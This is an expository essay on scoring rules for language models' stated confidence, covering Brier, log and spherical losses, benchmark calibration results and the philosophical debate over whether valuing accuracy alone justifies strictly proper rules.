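# Scoring rules for a language model's stated confidence, and epistemic values other than accuracy

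## What is graded when a language model states its confidence?

A language model can give an answer and a number for how likely that answer is to be correct. Developers can use the number to decide whether to trust the answer, pass the question to a stronger model or call in a person. A scoring rule is a function that takes this number and whether the answer was correct, and returns a grade. The best-known rule was introduced in 1950 to check rain forecasts. Philosophers later used the same family of functions to measure how good a state of belief is.

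*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this sample question: take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456, and round to the nearest whole number. Suppose a model answers 85 and says it is 80% confident. The answer is correct, because √867 is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4, and 4 × 21.354 rounds to 85. The 80% therefore gets a fairly good grade. If the model had rounded the root to 29.445 too early, it would have taken 5 as the digit and answered 107, and the same 80% would have received a bad grade.

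The outcome y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The stated confidence q is the probability the model gives that its answer is correct, here 0.8. Nobody observes p, the probability that the answer is correct given the information the model has. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, approximate p by drawing 50 responses to a question and calculating the share that are correct. This gives one estimate per question, so the run that arrived at 85 and the run that arrived at 107 would get the same estimate.

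"Accuracy" has two meanings here. Answer accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The accuracy of a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) is how close it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. If a model gives the wrong answer 107 but states only 5% confidence in it, its credence is accurate.

### Three standard rules

All the scores below are losses, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome y, (q − y)². The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The spherical score is 1 minus the ratio of that same probability to the length of the vector (q, 1 − q).

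| Rule | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong | q = 0.8, correct | q = 0.8, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Log | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Spherical | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 − (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The Brier and spherical losses never exceed 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. A model that claims certainty and is wrong gets an infinite log loss.

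The Brier score squares the distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome y because the plain distance |q − y|, though it seems more natural, can reward overclaiming. Suppose the model's credence p is 0.7. If it reports q, its expected Brier loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. Under the absolute score the order reverses, and claiming certainty has the lowest expected loss of the three.

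| Expected loss when p = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
| Spherical | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Absolute | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

If a model has probability p of being right and reports q, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected absolute loss is p + q(1 − 2p), which decreases as q increases if p is above one half and increases if p is below it. The best report under absolute loss is therefore 1 for any p above one half, even 51%, and 0 for any p below it. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes this result as an exercise.

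A scoring rule is proper if a model whose actual confidence is p minimises its expected loss by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The Brier, log and spherical scores are all strictly proper. A rule that assigns a loss of 1 when the stated confidence is on the wrong side of one half, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. At p = 0.7, reports of 0.7 and 0.99 both have an expected loss of 0.3, so the rule does not reward the honest report over the overconfident one.

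Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the best score on average, but not on every answer. Suppose a model's answers have a 0.7 probability of being correct. Reporting 0.9 gives a lower Brier loss than reporting 0.7 when an answer is correct (0.01 against 0.09), which happens seven times in ten. Its average loss is still higher, because its loss on a wrong answer is 0.81 instead of 0.49. One graded answer is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model exaggerates its confidence.

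### Two jobs for the same function

The same teaching notes use two imaginary forecasters, Alice and Babur, to distinguish two uses of a proper rule. The first is to measure how good a credence is. In this exercise, Alice has the right probability for a repeated event and Babur has a wrong one. Both report what they think, and Alice gets the better score in the long run. The second use is to elicit an honest report. In this exercise, Babur is tempted to announce something other than what he believes, but given his belief, he expects the best score from announcing it.

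The second job is the older concern. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the usual verification scores were leading forecasters astray. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster could ignore the scoring system or start "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. His formula adds up the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figure in the tables above. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could do no better than say 30% every time, which would score 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. He wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody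 but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

Philosophers arrived at these functions by trying to measure how good a state of belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines an epistemic utility function as one that takes a state of the world and a state of belief and returns a number for how good that state of belief is epistemically, leaving aside any practical benefit. The philosopher James M. Joyce gave the approach its modern form in 1998 with gradational accuracy, the idea that a credence is better the higher it is in a truth or the lower it is in a falsehood. Veritism is the view that accuracy of this kind is the only thing of final epistemic value, so for a veritist, choosing a scoring rule means choosing how to measure accuracy.

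This second tradition evaluates a credence directly against the truth, so there is no report for a forecaster to shade. The weather bureau wanted a strictly proper rule to discourage shading, and that reason does not automatically apply here. The claim that a measure of epistemic value must be strictly proper therefore needs a separate argument.

When researchers grade a finished language model, the scoring rule mostly serves as a measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues recommend the Brier score because it gives an incentive for truthful reporting, but their prompt does not mention any score, and the model learns nothing from its grade. The incentive could affect a model during training, or a model that knows the rule and adjusts to it. In an ordinary benchmark, the case for the Brier score has to rest on how well it measures.

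### What the number is

A language model's stated confidence is generated text, and experiments have to establish how, if at all, it relates to anything inside the model. With a human forecaster, we naturally assume that the belief comes before the report.

What the model writes depends on the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* prompts it for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 100 means completely certain, 50 means a coin flip, and 25 means a random guess among the four options. Other studies use a scale from 0 to 1, or verbal categories such as "almost certain". *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* compares prompting methods across models and datasets, and reports that the reliability of the scores depends strongly on how the model is asked.

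Some models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Wang and colleagues drew ten responses per question from three open reasoning models on a set of training problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (word or piece of a word) that it writes, so one can compute how probable the tokens of its answer were. This figure is no firmer a measure of confidence than the one the model states. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed in five open models and changed only the text before it. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The change also altered the ranking of the answers, so a simple rescaling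 would not correct it. Token probabilities also measure how likely a particular wording is, so a true answer with five common phrasings may have a low probability for each.

The stated number isn't a readout of those token probabilities either. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the position just after the answer explained 38%. They then copied that internal state from a question on which the model had reported low confidence into one on which it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. This is decent evidence that the model evaluates its answer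 before anyone requests a number, and that this evaluation influences the number.

It is less clear how much of the model's internal evaluation is preserved in the confidence it states. A companion paper with the same lead author, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found that the internal state just before an answer predicts both the stated confidence and a separate calibrated confidence measure, and that each prediction holds after accounting for the other measure. The paper concludes that both measures are lossy readouts of something richer. If so, q carries some information about the model's internal state but does not exactly reproduce an inner probability. Scoring rules can still be used, because they compare q only with the outcome. But a bad score may reflect either a poor evaluation or a poor translation of a good one into q, and we cannot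 tell which from the score alone.

### The event is the model's own answer

A language model picks an answer and then states the probability that it is correct, so unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains, the model influences the event on which it is graded. On a four-option question, a model that is sure option C is wrong could answer C, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier loss of 0. Such a model would be useless, but no strictly proper scoring rule prevents this, because the stated confidence is honest. A confidence score therefore has to be used alongside answer accuracy.

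Real results show a milder form of the same effect. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, in four groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question. The last column in the table is calculated from each model's answer accuracy, a. It gives a(1 − a), the Brier loss the model would have got by stating a confidence of a every time.

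| | Answer accuracy | Brier loss | Loss from always stating a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Random guesser stating 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

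The best models' stated confidences clearly carry some information about which of their answers are right. Opus 4.6 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the Brier score despite lower answer accuracy, so its confidences must have contributed more to its score. Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating the same confidence for every answer.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the random guesser's 0.1875 as the line that a model ought to beat, and count five models on the wrong side of it. That line is misleading. A random guesser scores well because it is usually wrong and says so, and p(1 − p) is smaller at 25% than at 55%. Opus 4.1 misses the line but beats its own constant report, so its confidences did carry information. Against the fairer comparison the verdict on Flash-Lite stands, while Sonnet 4 comes out merely uninformative.

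The Brier score combines several things, including calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often summarise miscalibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which has its own problems.

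The event being graded is "this answer is correct", so the confidence and the verdict must concern the same answer. Kim and Kang make this an explicit rule. In their experiments, models rating answers supplied by someone else gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. Writing a correct answer in the dataset's preferred form, instead of an accepted alias, raised confidence by 0.114, so the answer's form affected confidence more than its correctness did. These were mostly small open models, and larger ones may do better.

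### Who decides what counts as correct

To determine the outcome y for a language model's answer, someone has to write down what counts as correct, and usually a program applies that rule. Forecasts of rain mostly avoid this problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid most of it by using multiple-choice questions, but even they need a rule for replies with no usable answer. They score these as a random choice at 25% confidence, reasoning that dropping them would make models that refuse the hard questions look better than they are.

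The choice of grading rule matters more for free-text answers. Kim and Kang compared exact matching with a lenient rule that also accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Switching from the lenient rule to exact matching lowered answer accuracy by 0.106 on average across 15 combinations of model and dataset. The stated confidences did not change, so the same models looked more overconfident.

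In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but the grader marked only 82.9% of the answers correct. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated on the answers it gave at least 90% confidence, where it averaged 94.5% confidence and was right 94.8% of the time, but only 13 of the 20 answers it placed in the eighties were right. This is a small test by a single author at a company, and the figures for any one confidence band are rough.

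Sánchez rechecked the grader and found that it had failed correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", a stock ticker where the key had the company's legal name, or a date in another format. A matcher that accepted such equivalents changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right. These grading errors penalize confident models most. A correct answer given at 98% confidence should add 0.0004 to the Brier total, but it adds 0.96 if the grader marks it wrong. Under the original grading, models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers marked wrong. After a provisional regrading marked fewer answers wrong, the share was about 50%.

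## Does valuing accuracy alone single out the strictly proper rules?

Philosophers who score credences directly cannot appeal to Brier's worry that forecasters will shade their reports, and many of them hope to derive strict propriety from accuracy itself. These veritists value accuracy alone and hold that only strictly proper rules measure it legitimately. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard (2023), in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that these two claims conflict.

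They argue that accuracy alone does not exclude scoring rules that are not strictly proper, so either something besides accuracy has final value or those rules are sometimes legitimate. This matters because strict propriety is a premise in the best-known accuracy arguments that rational credences must obey the laws of probability and that people should revise them in the standard Bayesian way.

Their case starts from exam marking. Teachers want to reward accuracy, yet they use many different marking schemes. Under the familiar one, a right answer earns a mark and anything else earns nothing, so a student with no idea should always guess. A teacher who dislikes guessing can deduct a mark for each wrong answer. On a question with three options, a blind guess then loses a third of a mark on average, while a blank scores zero. Some teachers also ask students how sure they are. A student who claims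 to be extremely confident might earn two marks for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. That claim gives a higher expected mark than the familiar scheme only if the student's chance of being right is above 5/6. All these schemes give a perfect paper the top score. Teachers choose between them based on some further aim, such as discouraging trainee doctors from guessing.

One might object that marking an exam differs from scoring a credence. The teacher is trying to find out what the student knows, and there can be many ways to do that. The veritist already has the credence and wants to know how accurate it is. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that they are asking how to score credences with respect to accuracy, not what accuracy is. Everyone agrees that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is more accurate than one of 0.7, but they say that accuracy leaves open how to score them, just as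 a teacher who knew exactly what a student knew would still have to pick a marking scheme.

This reply partly succeeds, since the idea of closeness to the truth doesn't pick out a formula. But the analogy with exams is weaker than it looks. Deducting marks for wrong answers makes sense because students who know about the deduction answer differently. Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, says explicitly that believers do not choose their credences to get a good score, and he treats a scoring rule as a third party's tool for assessing them. If nobody responds to the rule, it is hard to say what "rewarding caution" in a credence means. The dilemma doesn't need the analogy, though, because the same point follows from the mathematics.

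### A family of rules with one proper member

One family of scoring rules sets the loss to |y − q|^a, which is the distance between the credence q and the outcome y, raised to some power a. The absolute score has a = 1 and the Brier score has a = 2. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard add a "liberal" rule with a = 3/2 and a "conservative" one with a = 3. For every positive a, a larger distance means a larger loss, so all these rules are truth-directed. Each also gives the best score to someone who is certain of all the truths and the worst to someone who is certain of all the falsehoods.

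The rules differ in which credence they recommend to someone who is uncertain. If the probability of the claim is p, the expected loss is p(1 − q)^a + (1 − p)q^a. When a is above 1, we can find the minimum by setting the derivative to zero, which gives p(1 − q)^(a−1) = (1 − p)q^(a−1). Rearranging this gives the odds of the best report:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(a−1))

At a = 2 the exponent is 1, so the best report is p itself. At a = 3/2 the exponent is 2, which squares the odds and makes the report more extreme than p. At a = 3 the exponent is one half, which moves the report from p towards 0.5.

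| Probability p | Best report, a = 3/2 | Best report, a = 2 | Best report, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.600 | 0.551 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.604 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.750 |

The gains from moving away from p are small. At p = 0.7, the cubic rule gives an expected loss of 0.122 for a credence of 0.7 and 0.110 for one of 0.604. With a = 3/2, the expected loss is 0.291 at 0.7 and 0.276 at 0.845. When a is 1 or less, the best report is always 0 or 1, except at p = 0.5. Only the Brier score is proper. The liberal and conservative rules fail even the weaker condition that allows ties, because an honest credence has a strictly higher expected loss than one moved away from p.

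Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest that the liberal rule might suit preachers and stockbrokers and the conservative rule doctors and engineers. Whether or not they are right, accuracy alone does not settle which rule to use. Truth-directedness determines only which of two credences in a claim is better once we know whether the claim is true, while expected loss also depends on how much better it is. Suppose someone moves from 0.7 to 0.8. If the claim is true, this lowers the loss by 0.05 under the Brier score and by 0.019 under the cubic rule. If the claim is false, it raises the loss by 0.15 under the Brier score and by 0.169 under the cubic rule. All the rules score a credence closer to the truth as better, but they differ in how they weigh an improvement in one case against a worsening in the other.

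Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, recounts a statistical version of this problem from Brier and a colleague, in which a forecaster must give tomorrow's temperature as a single number. The best answer is the most probable temperature if the forecaster is judged by exact hits, the median if by average absolute error, and the mean if by root-mean-square error. All three are recognisably measures of accuracy. The same thing happens with ten claims of which seven are true. If true claims count as 1 and false ones as 0, the mean is 0.7 and the median is 1, so the best single confidence to state for all ten is 1 under the absolute score and 0.7 under the Brier score.

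### What goes wrong with the absolute score

The absolute score has a worse problem when someone has credences in several related claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three claims, exactly one of which must be true. A person with no reason to favour any of them gives each a credence of 1/3. Whichever claim is true, this person's absolute loss is 2/3 on the true claim plus 1/3 on each false one, or 4/3 in total. A person who gives all three claims a credence of 0 loses 1 on the true claim and nothing on the others. The second person therefore scores better in every possible case, despite being certain that each claim is false when one must be true.

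The Brier score reverses the order. Credences of 1/3 lose 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, while credences of 0 still lose 1. Joyce makes the same comparison for the six faces of a fair die, where the absolute score again favours certainty that no face will come up. He uses the die example against the philosopher Patrick Maher, who had defended the absolute score as a natural measure.

For most purposes this is a decisive reason to reject the absolute score, but it is less clear that a veritist can use it. By the absolute measure, the credences of 0 are more accurate in every case, so the objection to them has to be that they are logically inconsistent. A veritist could answer that the absolute score must therefore be the wrong measure of accuracy, but would then be using a judgement about rational credences to choose the measure. An earlier proof by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew excludes the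 absolute score by requiring that inaccuracy depend on straight-line distance. The encyclopedia raises the related complaint that they give no reason for preferring that distance to the sum of the separate gaps.

### Agreement about order

Several philosophers have tried to derive strict propriety, or the Brier score itself, from more basic conditions. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia (2010) start from how two people rank the same claims. Suppose one person has credences of 0.3 and 0.6 in two claims, a second person has 0.6 and 0.9, and a third has 0.9 and 0.6. The first two people agree that the second claim is more likely, while the third ranks the claims the other way round. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia find it natural to say that the second person is closer to the first than the third person is. The sum of absolute differences from the first person's credences is 0.6 for both, so it doesn't reflect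 this judgment. The sum of squared differences does, because it is 0.18 for the second person and 0.36 for the third.

Combined with their other conditions, this requirement leaves only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it. A defender of strict propriety in general would find that too restrictive, because it also excludes the log and spherical scores. The encyclopedia questions the assumption that inaccuracy depends on the differences between credences and truth values, since it might depend on their ratios instead.

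Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply with an intuition of their own. Suppose three claims are all true. One forecaster gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. They find it intuitive that the second forecaster is more accurate, and say they would watch that forecaster's weather channel. But the first has the better Brier score, with a total of 0.77 against 0.81 (lower is better). They conclude that either such intuitions are unreliable or some of them support alternatives to strictly proper rules.

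| Total loss when all three claims are true | Credences 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | Credences 1, 1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Log | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| Spherical | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Absolute | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The example shows less than they claim. The spherical score is strictly proper and also favours the second forecaster, though only slightly. So the intuition counts against the Brier and log scores, but someone who shares it can still insist on a strictly proper rule. Their other reply is better. If we prefer two moderate errors to one perfect credence and one large error, that may be because we especially dislike large errors. That is an attitude to how inaccuracy should be distributed, and a veritist has no obvious right to assume it.

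### Trusting one's own credences

Joyce's main argument for strict propriety appeals to immodesty, which means expecting one's own credences to score better than any alternative. A modest person expects some other set of credences to score better than her own. Joyce compares her to someone who says "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The modest person's own beliefs give her a reason not to rely on them.

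The power rules show how odd her situation would be. If she had a credence of 0.7 and used the cubic rule, she would expect to do better at 0.604. Once there, she would expect to do better at 0.553, and then at 0.526, approaching one half without learning anything new. With a = 3/2, she would go from 0.7 to 0.845, then 0.967, then 0.999, becoming practically certain without new evidence. Joyce points out that the only credences that don't undermine themselves under these rules are 0, 1/2 and 1.

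To turn this into a constraint on scoring rules, Joyce needs credences that are clearly rational to hold, and he gets them from objective chance. He argues that for any probability, a believer could have evidence that it is the chance of some event and no other relevant information. By David Lewis's Principal Principle, her credence should then equal the chance. So every probability is the rational credence in some situation, and a good measure should not make any of them modest.

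Alan Hájek objects that some credences could not be chances. There may be no chance function defined over claims about the chances themselves, and the encyclopedia extends the worry to mathematical and ethical claims. The sample question about √867 is an example, because it is hard to see how 85 could have a 70% objective chance of being the right answer. But the objection is weaker against a rule that treats all claims alike than against one that varies with the content of the claim. If the score depends only on the credence and the truth value, one biased coin with a 0.7 chance of heads is enough to show that the rule must not make 0.7 modest, and the same rule applies to a credence of 0.7 in a piece of arithmetic. Joyce makes this point in a footnote, and it seems right.

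Immodesty may not follow from valuing accuracy alone. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard say that Joyce treats it as a requirement of rationality in its own right. He objects to modest credences because they are self-defeating, but he does not show that they make a person less accurate. If self-trust or coherence is worth having for its own sake, accuracy is not the only final value. One reply is that strictly proper rules best explain why rational people can trust their own credences. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think this supports only the claim that people who value rationality should use such rules, and rationality may involve more than accuracy.

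A veritist can reasonably defend veritism in general by deriving the value of coherence from accuracy, but using that derivation to argue for strict propriety would be circular. The encyclopedia describes the usual derivation: if a person's credences break the laws of probability, some other credences are more accurate in every possible case. The proof needs a suitable measure of accuracy, such as a strictly proper one, because under the absolute score coherent credences are sometimes less accurate than incoherent ones in every possible case.

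Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also argue that aiming at accuracy can conflict with coherence. Their example is about outright belief. Someone who believes whatever is probable enough may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose, but disbelieve that they will all lose. That conflict is real, but it does not carry over easily to credences, because a person can coherently have a credence of 0.999 in each ticket losing and 0 in all of them losing.

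### Scoring the same credence many times

J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew replace the appeal to self-trust with an idea from Frank Ramsey. Ramsey wrote that if someone will always have the same credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it is in general best for that credence to equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. They turn this into a test for measures of accuracy. Suppose a person must have the same credence in every claim in some set. A measure passes if the most accurate such credence, by that measure, is always the share of the claims that are true.

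If two of three claims are true, the answer should be 2/3. The Brier score gives 2/3, the cubic rule gives 0.586, and the rule with a = 3/2 gives 0.8. Williams and Pettigrew prove that among additive, continuous rules, those that pass the test are exactly the strictly proper ones. This result is better than the one from order-sensitivity because it keeps the log and spherical scores.

If k of n claims are true and a person has credence q in all of them, the total loss is k times the loss for a truth plus n − k times the loss for a falsehood. This is n times the loss that someone who gives a single claim a probability of k/n would expect from credence q. So passing the test means being strictly proper at every fraction, and continuity extends this to the numbers in between.

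For the same reason, the test gives the veritist little that is new. Anyone who prefers the cubic rule will say that 0.586 is the most accurate single credence for those three claims, since it has the smallest total cubic loss. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard discuss an earlier argument in which Pettigrew counted closeness to a calibrated credence as part of accuracy. They object that this rewards a second value, since improving calibration does not always improve accuracy, or the reverse. The newer test is harder to dismiss in this way because it only picks out the best credence when every claim gets the same one, and does not imply that calibrated credences are always better. But Ramsey's thought is persuasive largely because we already expect credences to match proportions, and a veritist still has to explain why that expectation is about accuracy.

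### From weak propriety to strict propriety

The argument from immodesty also has a gap that does not depend on veritism. It is a problem if a person expects another credence to do better than her own, but not obviously a problem if she expects it to do exactly as well, since she then has no reason to switch. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein (2021), in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, say that the main argument for strict propriety therefore supports only weak propriety, which allows such ties.

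They then show that any weakly proper measure that is also strictly truth-directed and additive is strictly proper. They call strict truth-directedness non-negotiable and regard additivity as common and plausible. So a philosopher with an argument for weak propriety needs no further argument to rule out ties.

The central part of the result concerns a single credence and has a short proof. Suppose a rule is weakly proper and strictly truth-directed but allows a tie, so that someone with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.8 to score exactly as well. We can split the move from 0.6 to 0.8 into two steps at 0.7. By weak propriety, the first step cannot reduce her expected loss. Since the whole move leaves her expected loss unchanged, the second step cannot increase it.

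A second person has a credence of 0.7. By strict truth-directedness, moving from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the loss if the claim is true and increases it if the claim is false. The second person thinks the claim is more likely to be true than the first person does, so if the move doesn't increase the expected loss for someone at 0.6, it must reduce it for someone at 0.7. She therefore expects a lower loss from 0.8 than from her own credence, which contradicts weak propriety. The same reasoning works for any pair of credences, and for ties in the other direction.

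Additivity extends the result to a whole set of credences. If the total score is a sum, we can change one credence and hold the others fixed, so each part of the sum must be weakly proper and strictly truth-directed by itself. Each part is then strictly proper, and so is the total.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) presents a theorem by Mark Schervish that allows another argument. The theorem shows how to build every proper rule from a set of weights on the numbers between 0 and 1. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, the weights are zero over some interval, and the loss is flat there. Strict truth-directedness does not allow flat stretches. The rule that scores a credence only by which side of one half it is on has two, one on each side.

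This argument is the most useful of them because it shows exactly which rules are still in dispute. The liberal and conservative rules are additive and strictly truth-directed, but they are not weakly proper. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard do not discuss the argument, but a defender of the dilemma can accept the theorem and reject its first premise, weak propriety. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein do not claim to derive weak propriety from accuracy, and the usual reasons for it rely on claims about self-trust and rational credence that Daoust and Côté-Bouchard have already questioned.

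Anyone who rejects weak propriety, however, has to hold that a person can have exactly the credence her evidence supports and still be right to expect a different credence to be more accurate. This is a stronger claim than that accuracy leaves some ties unbroken. The example of the cautious doctor does not make it easier to accept. A doctor who is 70% sure of a diagnosis can be cautious by ordering another test before she operates, without lowering her confidence to 60%. This kind of caution seems to concern how she acts on her credence, so it gives us little reason to change the measure of how good the credence is.

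A rule that uses a cubic loss can also be strictly proper. Joyce gives a recipe for completing a strictly proper rule once we have chosen the loss for truths. If the loss for a credence q in a truth is (1 − q)³, then a loss of (3q² − 2q³)/2 for the same credence in a falsehood makes the rule strictly proper. The conservative rule is improper because it cubes the distance for both truths and falsehoods. So a philosopher who has some special reason to cube the distance from a truth can still have a strictly proper rule, but the rule must treat truths and falsehoods differently.

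### What happens without additivity

The other premise someone might reject is additivity. Pruss (2022) shows in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety* that the theorem fails without it. His example uses two claims, exactly one of which is true, so a coherent person's credences in them add up to 1. If a person's credences don't add up to 1, Pruss replaces them with the nearest pair that does and takes the Brier score of that pair.

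Pruss's rule takes a person's credences in a claim and its negation, corrects them to the nearest pair that adds up to 1, and scores the corrected pair. Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 are corrected to 0.7 and 0.3, so both pairs get the same score whether or not the claim is true. The rule is strictly truth-directed, because moving either credence closer to the truth also moves the corrected pair closer. It is proper but not strictly proper, because someone with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 expects 0.8 and 0.4 to score exactly as well as her own.

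Pruss does not find additivity very plausible, and concludes that Campbell-Moore and Levinstein have not moved the debate much. Joyce leaves the question open. If we think the value of each credence depends on how it fits with the rest, we have no reason to expect the total value to be a simple sum. Pettigrew's *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (2022) drops additivity from the argument that credences should be probabilities, but keeps strict propriety as a premise, so strict propriety still needs its own defence.

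All of Pruss's ties involve incoherent credences, and his rule is strictly proper among credences that obey the laws of probability. The example therefore matters for proofs that credences should be coherent, but much less for grading a language model that states one number per answer. A single number between 0 and 1 has no other credence to conflict with, and a benchmark that scores each answer separately and averages the results is additive by design, so the step from weak to strict propriety is safe in that setting.

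### Is the whole project circular?

Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that the search for a purely accuracy-based argument was bound to fail. He challenges the claim that rational credences must be probabilities. Philosophers try to prove this claim by showing that any incoherent credences score worse than some coherent ones in every possible case. Norton works through the same power family and finds that the proof succeeds only at a = 2. It fails even at 1.99 or 2.01, though only slightly.

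The results become strange when a is further from 2. Take 28 claims of which exactly one is true, and let a = 4. The best credence in each is 1/4, and these credences add up to 7. Their total loss is 0.42 whichever claim is true, compared with 0.86 for the coherent credences of 1/28. If a is below 2, the best credences add up to less than 1. Norton says that someone with no prior commitment to probabilities should accept that different measures of accuracy give different results. He thinks that rejecting all of them except the Brier score amounts to choosing the measure that gives the desired answer. He makes the same objection to strictly proper rules in general, which researchers devised to keep the property that makes the Brier score favour probabilities.

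Part of this charge is too strong. Norton argues that any proof that credences must be probabilities needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion. But that is true of every valid proof, and not every valid proof is circular, because we can have good independent reasons for the premises. His more specific complaint is harder to answer, since the arguments for strict propriety do keep relying on judgements about which credences are rational. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard agree with him on this, although he doubts that credences must be probabilities at all and they ask only what veritists are entitled to say.

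Daoust and Côté-Bouchard seem to be right that valuing accuracy alone does not single out the strictly proper rules. Every argument so far also relies on a judgement about rational credence, self-trust or frequencies, or, in Levinstein's case, on the practical use of credences in making decisions. How much this matters depends on how committed one is to veritism. The added judgements are plausible, and a philosopher who is willing to value coherence as well as accuracy can accept them.

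### Grading a model without settling veritism

A developer who grades a language model wants its stated confidence q to match the probability p. That gives her a reason to want a strictly proper rule whatever has final epistemic value, so she does not have to be a veritist. Norton's objection does not apply to this reason either. He calls scoring rules that favour probabilities benign when they are used to elicit a probability, because everyone involved has already agreed that the answer should be a probability.

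The reason applies even when the model knows nothing about the score. Suppose a developer is choosing between two prompts for a model that is right 70% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model always states 70% with the first prompt and 60% with the second. Under the cubic rule, the average loss is 0.122 for the first prompt and 0.110 for the second, so the developer would pick the prompt that makes the model understate its confidence. Under the Brier score, the losses are 0.21 and 0.22, so she would pick the honest one. A developer who keeps the best-scoring prompt or model will get whichever stated confidences score best under the rule, even if the model has no incentive to produce them. Weak propriety would not be enough either, because a rule that allows ties can give an honest prompt and an overconfident one the same average score.

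If she still has some reason to care about cubic losses, she can use them without asking the model to shade its report. When the model states 70%, she can work out that the best report under the cubic rule would be 0.604 and calculate the cubic loss from that number, which is 0.062 if the answer is correct and 0.221 if it is wrong. Because she makes the adjustment herself, the model does best by stating its actual probability, and the combined rule is strictly proper. The same method works for any rule in the family with a above 1, but not for the absolute score, where the adjustment would turn both 0.51 and 0.99 into 1.

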